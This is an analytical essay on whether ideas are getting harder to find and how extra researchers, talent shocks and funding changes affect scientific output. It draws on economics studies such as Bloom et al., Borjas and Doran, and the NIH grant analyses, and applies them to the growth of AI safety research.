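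The figure for the whole economy is the least convincing. It relies on total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that nobody should use total factor productivity to measure innovation. It fell in the US between 1976 and 1983, and it is hard to believe that Americans knew less in 1983 than in 1976.

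Research also takes time to produce results. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the same year's researchers, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity for years afterwards. A fixed delay would lower every year's figure by the same proportion if effort grew at a steady rate, but it would create a false downward trend if growth sped up. Suppose results take three years to appear, and a field of constant size begins to double its staff every three years. Results per researcher will seem to halve, although nobody has become less productive. Technical staff in AI safety roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so this error could be large.

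The estimated fall in research productivity for chips also depends on which research we count. It ranges from eightfold to 26-fold under different rules, and is 347-fold if we count only Intel, which did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Even an eightfold fall is large, so the result for chips is fairly secure. AI safety has no equally reliable measure of its output or its input.

### Less able recruits

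Part of the decline may come from a change in who does research. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The share of the labour force in research tripled during that time, mainly because many more people went to college. Such an expansion lowers average ability if the most able people enter research first.

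Ekerdt and Wu inferred researchers' ability from their earnings because they could not observe it directly. People who moved from research to other work earned less than researchers who stayed, which suggests that those close to leaving were less able than average. The spread of researchers' earnings has also widened since 1960, as it would if the profession had taken in more people of lower ability. However, pay is an imperfect guide to research ability, and the estimates for early decades rely on a model of how ability is distributed. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a study from Denmark, where the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially after a 2002 policy change expanded enrolment.

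Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending by the average pay of graduates. They thought this allowed for the effect, since less able researchers are paid less. But if the average graduate has also become less able, that pay understates what a researcher of constant ability costs, and the method overstates how much research effort the money bought. Their estimate of the economy's research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. A halving of ability would account for a factor of two, leaving a fourfold fall to explain.

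This part of the decline should stop when the share of people in research stops rising, so Ekerdt and Wu call it transitional. AI safety is still growing quickly, which makes it vulnerable to the same decline, especially if training programmes lower their standards to fill places. But the field employs a tiny fraction of all researchers, so it cannot have used up the supply of able people. Its early members joined because the subject worried them when few others took it seriously, and they were not necessarily the most able machine-learning researchers of their time. Now that the field has more money and prestige, some recruits may be more able than its founders. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

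### The burden of knowledge

In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the Jones law) proposed another reason why research gets harder. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it. *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?* (Shkliarevsky, 2022) describes this "burden of knowledge" as a result of the success of earlier research. People can respond by studying for longer or by specialising, and specialists have to work in larger teams to cover the same range of knowledge. Jones found signs of both responses among inventors, who were older when they first obtained a patent and worked in larger teams than before.

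Longer study can explain only a small part of the declines in the table. If researchers begin productive work at 30 instead of 25 and retire at 65, they lose an eighth of their working lives. Specialisation could reduce productivity more, because specialists spend time coordinating and may not recognise a useful idea from another subject, but its effect is harder to measure.

The burden of knowledge is light in most of AI safety because newcomers have little field-specific material to master. Many people learn enough to contribute during a fellowship of a few months, and experienced machine-learning researchers can switch to safety about as quickly. Few experiments on current chatbots require knowing what safety researchers wrote in 2015. Theoretical work such as agent foundations is an exception because it draws on logic, probability and decision theory.

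But AI safety research does draw on machine learning, which takes time to learn. A person who wants to study the inside of a large language model has to know how such models work and how to run experiments on them. The field's own literature is also growing fast. In 2025 more than ten AI safety papers a day appeared on arXiv, too many for anyone to read carefully. Researchers don't need most of these papers as background, so the growth strains their attention more than it lengthens their training.

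### Attention in large fields

In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans studied how attention changes as fields grow, using about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers in a year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already famous. The list of most-cited papers changed less, and a new paper had a smaller chance of joining it. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many papers rely on the ones everyone recognises. They also suggest that it becomes harder for a new idea to gain a following, because other new papers replace it before many people have read it.

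Parts of AI safety have the conditions for this. Most of the field's conference papers are on interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training. Many of the authors are newcomers, who probably cite the best-known work because they have not had time to find the rest. Adding researchers to these crowded topics could produce many more papers but few new directions.

However, AI safety is still much smaller than the subjects where the effect was strongest. It also has a source of turnover that most sciences lack, since a famous benchmark becomes useless once new models answer nearly every question correctly. Many safety researchers share their work through forums and company reports, where an unusual idea may reach the right readers even if it is not highly cited. Measuring how long papers stay on the field's most-cited list would show whether attention is already settling on the same papers.

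### Small teams and disruptive papers

Researchers often use the disruption index to distinguish new directions from extensions of existing work. It relies on the idea that if a paper replaces the work it built on, later authors will cite the new paper and stop citing the older ones. The index is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite the references but not the paper. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 2, the index is 0.4. The index ranges from −1 to 1. A paper scores −1 if later authors always cite it together with its sources.

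In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied the disruption index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They found that small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. This does not show that working in a smaller team makes people more original, because some work needs many people, and that work is often the development of something already known. Applying human feedback to GPT-3, for example, took a much larger team than the first experiments did, but a smaller team would probably not have made the project more original. The finding is still a reason for funders to keep supporting some small groups as the field grows, because large organisations may not do the same kind of work.

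Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk drew much wider attention to the index in 2023, when they reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. Their data covered about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) attributed the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A software bug had left 972,161 papers with this score out of a published chart, but they were still in the analysis. When Holst and colleagues removed such records, the decline for papers almost disappeared, and the decline for patents became much smaller. They also checked 100 papers and 100 patents listed without references, and found that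 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents had some. Because such records became rarer over time, Holst and colleagues concluded that the falling average mostly reflected better record-keeping.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that their critics had used a poor database for much of their analysis. About a fifth of the entries they could check were not research, and the database included 456 *For Dummies* guides. Even among papers with references, the average disruptiveness ranking fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. In a statistical model that adjusted for missing references, the disruptiveness index fell by 0.082, nearly as much as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

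The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. According to Park and colleagues, a difference of 0.082 can move a paper from the middle of the ranking to the top 7%, so most papers must have very similar scores. A small change in the average can therefore cause a large change in rank. The index probably still declines somewhat after the faulty records are removed, but the size of the decline depends on how it is measured.

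*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the trend, and a large majority report a decline. Some of these use the text of patents or the features of products instead of citations. But many of the 105 rely on the same few databases, and three of the five people who compiled the list wrote the 2023 paper.

The index may also not measure disruption at all. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reanalysed data from a study that compared countries. Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers, compared with 26.9% for China. Larrègue and Gingras think this may reflect citation habits in small or poorly funded research systems, or a preference for local sources. A paper can also score 0.33 with only three later papers in the calculation. The index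 can miss important work too. For example, the sparse autoencoder papers of 2023 would score low if later authors also cited the older research behind them.

Young fields are among the exceptions to the general decline. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, but they also cite a study that found AI patents had become less disruptive over two decades. A third study they cite found that AI researchers who moved from universities to companies then produced less disruptive work. That could matter for AI safety, where companies employ many of the leading researchers, but people who take such jobs may be at a point in their careers when they would have changed direction anyway.

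The result on the list most relevant to what more researchers would add comes from 41 million papers published between 1965 and 2020. The share with a positive disruption index fell from nearly 50% to under 20%, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If the index is roughly right, decades of growth added mostly papers that extended earlier work, which suggests that a ninefold increase in papers does not mean nine times as many new ideas. Papers that extend earlier work are still valuable in AI safety, where people need to test a promising method on many models before they can rely on it.

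### Steady gains and jumps

It is hard to tell from growth rates averaged over decades whether progress was steady. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has an unusually detailed record of its progress because its developers test each proposed change in large numbers of games. Erdil and colleagues used the record from 2013 to 2024 and measured output by how much less computing power the program needed to play equally well. They counted a gain of 100 points on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, as roughly a doubling of efficiency. They measured input by the number of tests completed each day.

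Efficiency grew by 55% a year on average, and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second, as Bloom and colleagues do in some of their calculations, gives a value of 2.4 for r, the long-run return to research effort. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full Jones law, r was only 0.83. The simple method's result was therefore too high by a factor of almost three, even with excellent data. They estimated λ at 0.39, so doubling the number of tests would at first make progress about 31% faster. The tests use computing power, so this is not an estimate of what twice as many programmers would achieve.

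After a period of steady gains, Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Neural networks came from decades of research outside computer chess, which the count of Stockfish tests doesn't include. More tests of the older program might never have produced the same improvement. Erdil and colleagues chose a statistical model that allows for jumps, but its simulations rarely produced one this large. They also made sure that the data used to fit the model included the jump. If fitted only to the earlier years, the model would have implied that such a jump was almost impossible.

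Jumps of this size are rare in the history of technology. The research group AI Impacts searched for them and found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each advanced some measure further than a century of progress at the earlier rate would have. The group looked partly at cases where people already suspected a jump, so its list can't be used to estimate how often such jumps happen in a typical technology.

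AI safety could benefit from a similar jump because it can borrow from a much larger neighboring field, as it did with sparse autoencoders. People who know both fields may therefore be especially valuable, and the number of papers or staff would do little to help predict their discoveries. But Stockfish's developers could quickly confirm that the neural network helped, because the program won more games. There is no such test for a safety method meant for systems more capable than today's, so even a great advance might at first be hard to distinguish from other promising papers.

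## What happens when researchers or knowledge are suddenly added or removed

Extra researchers help a field make progress, but progress also attracts researchers, so a correlation between headcount and results can't show how much the extra people added. Natural experiments avoid this problem by using events that changed the number of researchers for reasons unrelated to how promising their work was.

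One such event was the German civil service law of April 1933, under which the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from universities whatever they worked on. Some of them went to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, examined 166 classes of US patents in which chemistry professors from German and Austrian universities had been active. In the 60 classes where émigré professors held patents, American inventors obtained 149.3 patents per class each year before 1933 and 287.3 afterwards. That rise includes everything else that happened to American chemistry, such as the Second World War. In the other 106 classes, where only non-émigré professors held patents, the number rose from 218.4 to 248.6. Subtracting one rise from the other gives

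(287.3 − 149.3) − (248.6 − 218.4) = 107.8

extra patents per class each year. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that both groups of classes would have grown by the same amount if the émigrés had never come. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before the event, which makes the assumption more plausible but cannot prove it.

### The loss of people and buildings in Germany

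*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared German university departments that lost many scientists in the same dismissals with those that lost few, and departments that were heavily bombed in the Second World War with those that escaped bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied across departments). Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations. Only the damage from the dismissals persisted in the long run.

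A tenth of a department's staff and a tenth of its buildings may cost very different amounts, so a funder can't assume that spending on scientists is four times as valuable as spending on laboratories. Part of the effect of losing staff also comes from the work that the dismissed scientists would have done themselves. Many of them continued that work in Britain or America, so Germany lost more than science as a whole did.

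The difference in how long the damage lasted is more informative. A government can rebuild a laboratory within a few years, but a department that has lost its best people may struggle to attract others. According to Moser and colleagues, Waldinger's related work traced the lasting decline to weaker hiring. Colleagues who stayed did not become less productive, but the dismissed professors' doctoral students had worse careers. On this evidence, leading scientists mattered more through the people they trained and attracted than through their influence on established colleagues.

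The result for buildings is a poor guide to the importance of computing power in AI safety. A mathematician in 1944 could keep working without an office, but a team that studies large language models can run few experiments without chips.

### When a leading scientist dies

Sudden deaths are useful natural experiments because their timing has nothing to do with how well a field is doing. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. They came from roughly the top 5% of the profession, judged by citations, grants, patents and honours, and had an average of 47 coauthors each at American medical schools. The study compared these coauthors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators did not die.

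After a scientist died, their coauthors' output fell by 5% to 8%, with each paper weighted by how often its journal is cited. The fall took three or four years to become clear, and output did not recover. If 47 coauthors each lose 5% to 8% of their output, together they lose the normal output of two to four people, in addition to the dead scientist's own work.

The loss of a writing partner could explain part of the fall, but the coauthors' output of papers written without the star also fell, by about 5%. The coauthors who had worked with the star most often or most recently did not suffer significantly more than the rest, and the star's links to the panels that award federal grants made little difference. The fall was much larger among the quarter of coauthors whose subjects were closest to the star's. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, though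 they describe the evidence as circumstantial and could not test every way an eminent scientist might help a colleague's career.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looks at everyone who published on the same topics as 452 scientists who died, not just their coauthors. About half of the deaths followed a long illness. An algorithm grouped papers by subject keywords and the words in their titles and abstracts. This gave 3,076 narrow subfields in which the dead scientists had worked, and 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

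Former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the affected subfields. The fall is larger than in the earlier study, partly because this figure excludes their papers on other topics. Everyone else published 8.6% more. Since collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, the two changes together imply a rise of about 5% in a subfield's total output, close to the study's direct estimate of 5.2%. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

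Most of the new papers came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central questions, but drew on more recent research and mostly did not cite the dead scientist. The increase was greatest among papers that later became very highly cited. It was also concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially eminent figure, which suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to compete with that person. Few of the stars could have formally kept outsiders out, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a federal grant panel and another three had edited a journal.

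The outsiders did not publish more in total, because they wrote less in the subfields they came from. The deaths therefore changed what scientists worked on more than how much they produced. The results also do not show that the stars were harmful throughout their careers. The study compares only a star's last years with the period after the death, and the rise in papers was largest where the star's work had already been losing momentum. Azoulay and colleagues add that a dominant figure might be useful in a new field, where shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on one another's work. They also warn against applying the results to sciences that are organized differently, such as those where people work alone or depend on a few very expensive machines.

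### Two groups of émigrés

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. From 1992 to 2008, those 336 published an average of 27 papers each, compared with fewer than seven for mathematicians already in America. They knew different mathematics from their American colleagues because the two countries had been largely cut off from each other for decades. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 in statistics.

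*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) used this difference to form a comparison group. It measured how closely each American mathematician's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of subjects, and compared those with heavy overlap to those without. Hardly anyone had expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so the Americans had not chosen their subjects with the newcomers in mind.

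The Americans with overlapping interests became less productive. A mathematician whose subjects matched the Soviet pattern perfectly would have published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose subjects were unrelated to it. Over 17 years that is 2.2 papers, or about a third of the average American's output. But nobody's subjects matched perfectly. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation with the Soviet pattern was 0.63, for which the predicted loss is 1.4 papers, or about a fifth of the average. Borjas and Doran also tried two other measures of overlap. The fall in papers could have been due to chance with one of them, but citations clearly fell with all three measures.

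Some of the affected Americans moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing, and the chance of writing an outstanding paper fell. The émigrés' own students did better than others at the same universities, but the students of Americans in competing subjects did worse, by a larger margin. The émigrés' papers roughly replaced those the Americans no longer wrote. Borjas and Doran found no sign that the total amount of mathematics had grown much.

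The chemists who fled to the United States in the 1930s seem to have had the opposite effect. The patent classes they worked in gained an estimated 107.8 extra patents each, or 75.4 after adjusting for foreign patenting, the age of each class and agreements between companies to share patents. The adjusted figure is an increase of 31% and excludes the émigrés' own patents. However, the émigrés may have moved into classes that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate based on the classes in which dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933, when they could not have been planning for American careers. This estimate gave an increase of 71%.

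The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When Moser and colleagues accounted for each class's earlier trend, many of the yearly estimates were no longer statistically significant. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year, counting a patent once in every class it belongs to. Only 26 dismissed professors became active in the United States, and only half of those held US patents. So few people seem unlikely to have caused such a large increase by themselves. Moser and colleagues regard the professors as a sign of where a larger group of émigrés worked, including junior chemists in the same fields.

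| | Soviet mathematicians | German and Austrian chemists |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals in the study | 336 | 26 professors |
| Output that the main estimate covers | Papers by Americans already active | Patents by all US inventors except the émigrés |
| Established researchers | Less productive where subjects overlapped | No more productive than before |
| Newcomers | Harder to find academic posts | Many joined the émigrés' fields |
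| Total output | Little or no growth | At least 31% more patents in the émigrés' fields |

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because their main estimates cover different people. Neither study found that established researchers benefited. In chemistry, the increase came from American inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never held a patent in any of the 166 classes.

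Universities had a limited number of posts for mathematicians, and in 1991–92 people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty jobs in the field. Unemployment among new American PhDs in mathematics had reached 12% in 1991. Journals also had limited space, and readers had limited time. Nothing similar limits the number of patents, and a chemical company that expects to profit from an invention can hire more chemists. The chemists also tended to work in areas where American inventors were relatively weak, as the lower number of patents in their patent classes before 1933 suggests. The Soviet mathematicians caused the most displacement in areas where Americans were already doing similar work.

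The displacement in mathematics might have lasted even with more time. Citation losses were larger after 2000 than in the 1990s, so universities had evidently not made enough room for everyone even after a decade.

### Losing and gaining access to ideas

The supply of ideas can change even if the number of researchers stays the same. In 1914 the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues and journals on the other side, and after the war the Allied countries boycotted German and Austrian scientists for several years. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies the consequences by comparing scientists who had relied on the best recent research from abroad with those who had relied on the best recent research from home.

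After 1914, scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. The loss was twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3%. The war disrupted science in many other ways, but these disruptions would distort the comparison only if they harmed scientists who relied on foreign research more than the others. This could have happened if, for example, those scientists also needed foreign instruments.

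The Soviet collapse shows that publishing research is not always enough to spread it. American publishers had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, yet after 1990 American mathematicians cited old Soviet papers about 40% more than the earlier trend would predict. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, despite asking everyone in America who might know how to solve it. A visiting Soviet mathematician, Nicolai Reshetikhin, told him that people in the Soviet Union had done a great deal of work on such problems. Better access to Soviet knowledge did not prevent the losses from competition, and Borjas and Doran measured only the net effect of access and competition.

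Sometimes researchers need a physical sample as well as the paper that describes it. *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011), by Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern, examined biological resource centres, which store cell lines and microorganisms, check that they are correctly labelled, and send them to any qualified laboratory. Important samples are more likely to end up in a centre, so a simple comparison with other samples would exaggerate the centres' benefits. Furman and Stern therefore studied whole collections that moved to a centre for reasons unrelated to the value of particular samples. After the moves, researchers cited the papers linked to those samples substantially more than comparable papers. However, citations are an indirect measure, and some of these researchers may have switched from other samples.

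### Posts and mentors in AI safety

AI safety is in a better position than American mathematics was in 1992, because its largest private funder is expanding quickly and organisations can create new posts. But the number of people looking for posts may be growing even faster. McAleese counted about 600 technical staff in 2025, and 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish fellowships in 2026. To employ half of these fellows, the organisations on McAleese's list would have to roughly triple their technical staff. Companies and universities not on the list can hire some, and some fellows already have jobs to return to.

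The fellows also differ from the Soviet mathematicians, who were already among the best in the world when they arrived. Beginners are unlikely to push established safety researchers out of their jobs, but they may compete with one another for a limited number of posts. In that case, training more of them would give employers more candidates to choose from without adding an equal number of researchers. Funding posts would then add more researchers than funding another training programme.

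Adding mentors is harder than adding posts, since researchers take years to become experienced. If each mentor can supervise eight fellows a year, the 2026 fellows would need between 250 and 310 mentors, about half of the technical staff McAleese counted. Supervising also leaves mentors less time for research. The German evidence suggests that a good supervisor makes a lasting difference to a student's career, so programmes that grow by giving each mentor more fellows could lose much of their benefit. But that evidence comes from doctoral students in the 1930s, who depended on one professor for years, while a fellow can learn from many people and read most of the field's work online.

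The effect of newcomers probably also depends on which topic they choose. People who choose a crowded topic such as interpretability are more likely to duplicate or displace existing work than people who choose a less studied one such as AI control. An experienced researcher who moves into a less studied area might attract others to it, as the émigré chemists apparently did. But the chemists' followers could earn money from their inventions, whereas safety researchers usually need funding for work that produces no profit.

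### Exceptional people and access in AI safety

If the top 5% of AI safety researchers, only about 30 of the people McAleese counted, matter as much as the top 5% of life scientists, losing a few could noticeably slow the work of many others. It is much less clear how a funder could add such people. The life scientists had earned their reputations over decades, whereas a funder has to guess which 25-year-old will turn out to be exceptional. Hiring a leading safety researcher away from another safety team helps the new team but may add nothing to the field. Recruiting an equally able person from general machine learning would add to the field if their skill carries over.

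The deaths of life scientists also raise the question of whether prominent safety researchers discourage outsiders. They do not seem to stop people from publishing, since most of the field's recent conference papers have no recorded link to its known organisations. They could still influence which projects funders support, which may be partly useful because a field without agreed methods can gain from having some people set a common direction. Their influence would be more worrying if that direction were wrong, and nobody can yet test this the way a drug trial can test a medical theory.

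Most AI safety research is free on preprint servers and forums, so access to papers is rarely a problem. The closer parallel to 1914 is the divide between people inside the leading AI companies and everyone else. Outsiders often cannot study a model before its release, examine its internal computations or read the company's unpublished results. If safety researchers depend on the newest models as much as scientists in 1914 depended on the best new papers, giving outsiders access could make many existing researchers more productive. The war is only indirect evidence for this, because researchers study models as well as getting ideas from them, and an older model works just as well for some questions.

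Models that anyone can download are much like the samples in a biological resource centre. For example, the smaller of the two teams that worked on sparse autoencoders in 2023 used free models, so other groups could repeat its experiments on the same models. But access to models carries a risk that access to most papers does not, because people can use a powerful model to cause harm or remove its safeguards. Companies can reduce this risk by giving selected outside teams access to their systems. If more teams qualify than a company can admit, it could choose among them by lottery and later compare the results of the teams it admitted with those of the teams it didn't, which would directly measure the value of access in AI safety.

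## What happens when research funding changes

Few funders can send a field experienced researchers, as the dismissals of 1933 did for American chemistry, but they can give it money. With a larger budget, organisations can hire more researchers, buy equipment, assistants or free time so that their existing researchers each achieve more, or pay the same people more for the same work. Only the first two produce extra research, at least at first, and a spending total does not show how much money went to each of the three uses.

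### Higher pay for the same researchers

Most research spending goes on salaries. If few additional people have the right skills, employers with new grants bid against one another for the same staff. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used US wage data to show that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in subjects related to defence. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (Romer, 2001) cites some of its figures for the military build-up of 1980 to 1984. Federal research spending rose by 11% relative to GDP, which raised physicists' pay by an estimated 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. If spending on physicists also rose by 11%, it bought only about 4.5% more of their time. A general boom in engineers' pay is an unlikely explanation,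 because mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did little defence work and got no such rises, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Postrel).

Romer notes that if salaries are the only cost, spending equals the number of researchers, N, times their average wage, w. How a budget increase divides between more researchers and higher wages depends on the elasticity of supply, ε, the percentage increase in researchers that follows a 1% rise in pay. If ε is constant, doubling the budget multiplies w by 2^(1/(1+ε)) and N by 2^(ε/(1+ε)).

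Suppose a field employs 100 researchers at $200,000 each, and its budget doubles from $20 million to $40 million. If the supply of researchers responds weakly to pay (ε = 0.25), the field ends up with 115 researchers at $348,000 each. Nearly $15 million of the extra $20 million goes to higher pay for the original 100. The table shows the results for other elasticities. Its last column uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's value of 0.75 for λ, the elasticity of progress with respect to research effort.

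| Elasticity of supply, ε | Pay | Researchers | Speed of research if λ is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | no change | no change |
| 0.25 | 1.74 times | 1.15 times | 1.11 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times | 1.30 times |
| 4 | 1.15 times | 1.74 times | 1.52 times |
| Unlimited | no change | 2 times | 1.68 times |

Goolsbee calculates that conventional estimates of what government research spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high because the spending raises researchers' wages. It also harms employers who receive none of the money, since they have to match the higher pay and can then afford less research. In AI safety, a well-funded organisation that raises salaries could make it harder for a university group to keep its staff.

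Higher pay should attract more people eventually, but the response can be slow. Romer blamed American universities, which did little to expand science teaching when demand for scientists rose. They awarded about as many undergraduate computer science degrees at the end of the 1990s as in the early 1980s, although personal computers and the internet arrived in between. Students from abroad responded much more. From 1986 to 1995, the number of US citizens earning doctorates in natural science and engineering each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number of non-citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Romer recommended that the government pay for more training, instead of only subsidising the employers who compete for graduates.

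Recruiting may be easier for AI safety than for a whole science, because the field is small and can draw on everyone in machine learning. However, it has to compete with AI companies' salaries. Higher pay can bring in people who would otherwise have built commercial products. But funders usually have to pay the same to people who would have stayed anyway, and those raises add nothing to the field immediately.

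### Grants near the cut-off

Comparing scientists who have grants with those who don't would exaggerate the effect of money, since reviewers try to choose the best applicants. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. Reviewers score each application, and the NIH generally funds the best-scoring ones until the money runs out. Applicants just above the cut-off should differ little from those just below it, so a later gap in their output is probably due to the grants. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

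In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) applied this approach to applications from 1980 to 2000 for the R01, the NIH's standard research grant. A grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years. That was a 7% increase, so a similar applicant without the grant published about 14 papers.

Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that scientists compete for money from many sources, and those who narrowly miss one grant often find another. If the unsuccessful applicants replaced 80% of the money, for example, the successful ones had only $340,000 more to spend, so the extra paper cost $340,000 instead of $1.7 million. The replacement money might otherwise have gone to other scientists, so the gap between the two groups may understate what the NIH's budget as a whole achieves. Freeman and Van Reenen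 (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, note that the effect was larger for younger scientists, who probably have fewer other sources of money.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied whole research areas instead of individual applicants, each defined as one disease studied with one scientific approach, such as cancer and cell signalling. About 180 review committees, each covering a scientific topic, scored the applications, and 27 institutes and centres, mostly organised by disease or part of the body, decided how many they could afford. Of an area's applications that score close to a funding cut-off, about half should succeed. If seven out of ten do, the area has received two more grants than expected, for reasons close to chance. The four economists called this extra money a windfall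 and used it to estimate how funding affected later patents by drug and biotechnology companies.

An additional $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 additional patents, or about one for every two or three grants. The count included company patents that did not cite NIH research, so it would not have risen if public money had only replaced the companies' own work. Half of the patents that built on the research were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so a funder who judged the grants only by progress on their intended disease would have missed those patents. A funder of interpretability research could make the same mistake if the resulting methods turn out to be most useful in evaluations.

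Funders also want to know how much they would lose by cutting the weakest projects. Three of the same economists and Matt Clancy studied this using NIH grants. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they used peer review scores to identify the grants from 1980 to 2007 that a much smaller NIH would not have made, then looked for links between those grants and new drugs. More than half of the drugs approved in the US since 2000 had such a link, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*.

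A drug linked to a grant might still have been developed without it. If a drug drew on five grants, and each had a 40% chance of being cut, the chance that at least one would have been cut is 92%. The finding still gives funders a reason not to assume that low-scoring projects are worthless.

### A budget that doubles and then stops growing

From 1998 to 2003, the NIH's annual spending rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Growth then slowed abruptly, and by 2007 the budget was worth 6.6% less than in 2004 after adjusting for inflation. The table adds up Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for R01 and equivalent grants.

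| Year | Applications | Grants awarded | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 20,483 | 6,266 | 31% |
| 2003 | 24,702 | 7,450 | 30% |
| 2006 | 29,221 | 6,061 | 21% |

The number of these grants rose by only 19% while the budget nearly doubled, so much of the money must have gone into larger grants and other programmes. Three years after the doubling ended, the NIH awarded fewer of these grants than before the doubling began. Applicants responded by submitting more proposals. Among scientists who won their first grant in 1998, 61% had succeeded with their original proposal. By 2007 that share had fallen to 28%, and the other winners had spent time revising and resubmitting their proposals.

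Higher pay doesn't seem to have absorbed most of the increase. The budget grew by 76% during the doubling when adjusted for consumer prices, and by 66% when adjusted for the prices of biomedical research, which include salaries. Research prices therefore rose by only about 6% relative to consumer prices. Immigration may help explain why, as the number of postdocs (junior researchers on temporary contracts) grew by 18%, and many of the additional ones came from abroad.

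Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that doubling the NIH's budget raised scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew steadily after 1999, with no obvious acceleration. But without the doubling, growth might have slowed, or the papers might have been worse. Freeman and Van Reenen think the NIH would probably have got more science from the same money if it had increased spending more evenly.

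Their argument rests on a simple equation for the number of researchers in year t:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ)K(t−1)

Here I is the number of people who enter the field each year and δ is the share who leave each year. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 5% leave each year, and the goal is 2,000. If the field grows by 200 people a year, it reaches 2,000 in five years, and its yearly intake rises from 250 to 290. The next year it needs only 100 new people to replace those who leave, so intake has to fall by about two thirds at a time when many people are finishing their training. If the field grows by 50 people a year instead, it takes 20 years to reach 2,000, and intake then falls from about 148 to 100.

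Fast growth is also disruptive, and Freeman and Van Reenen assume that doubling its speed more than doubles the cost of the disruption. If that cost rises with the square of each year's growth, it is four times as high for the five-year expansion as for the 20-year one. But researchers who join sooner also contribute sooner. If AI could transform the world within a few years, as Coefficient Giving thinks, a 20-year expansion of AI safety would be far too slow. The field could still keep money in reserve to reduce the damage from a later slowdown. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend such "bridge funding" to protect research from sudden changes.

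### Interrupted and cancelled grants

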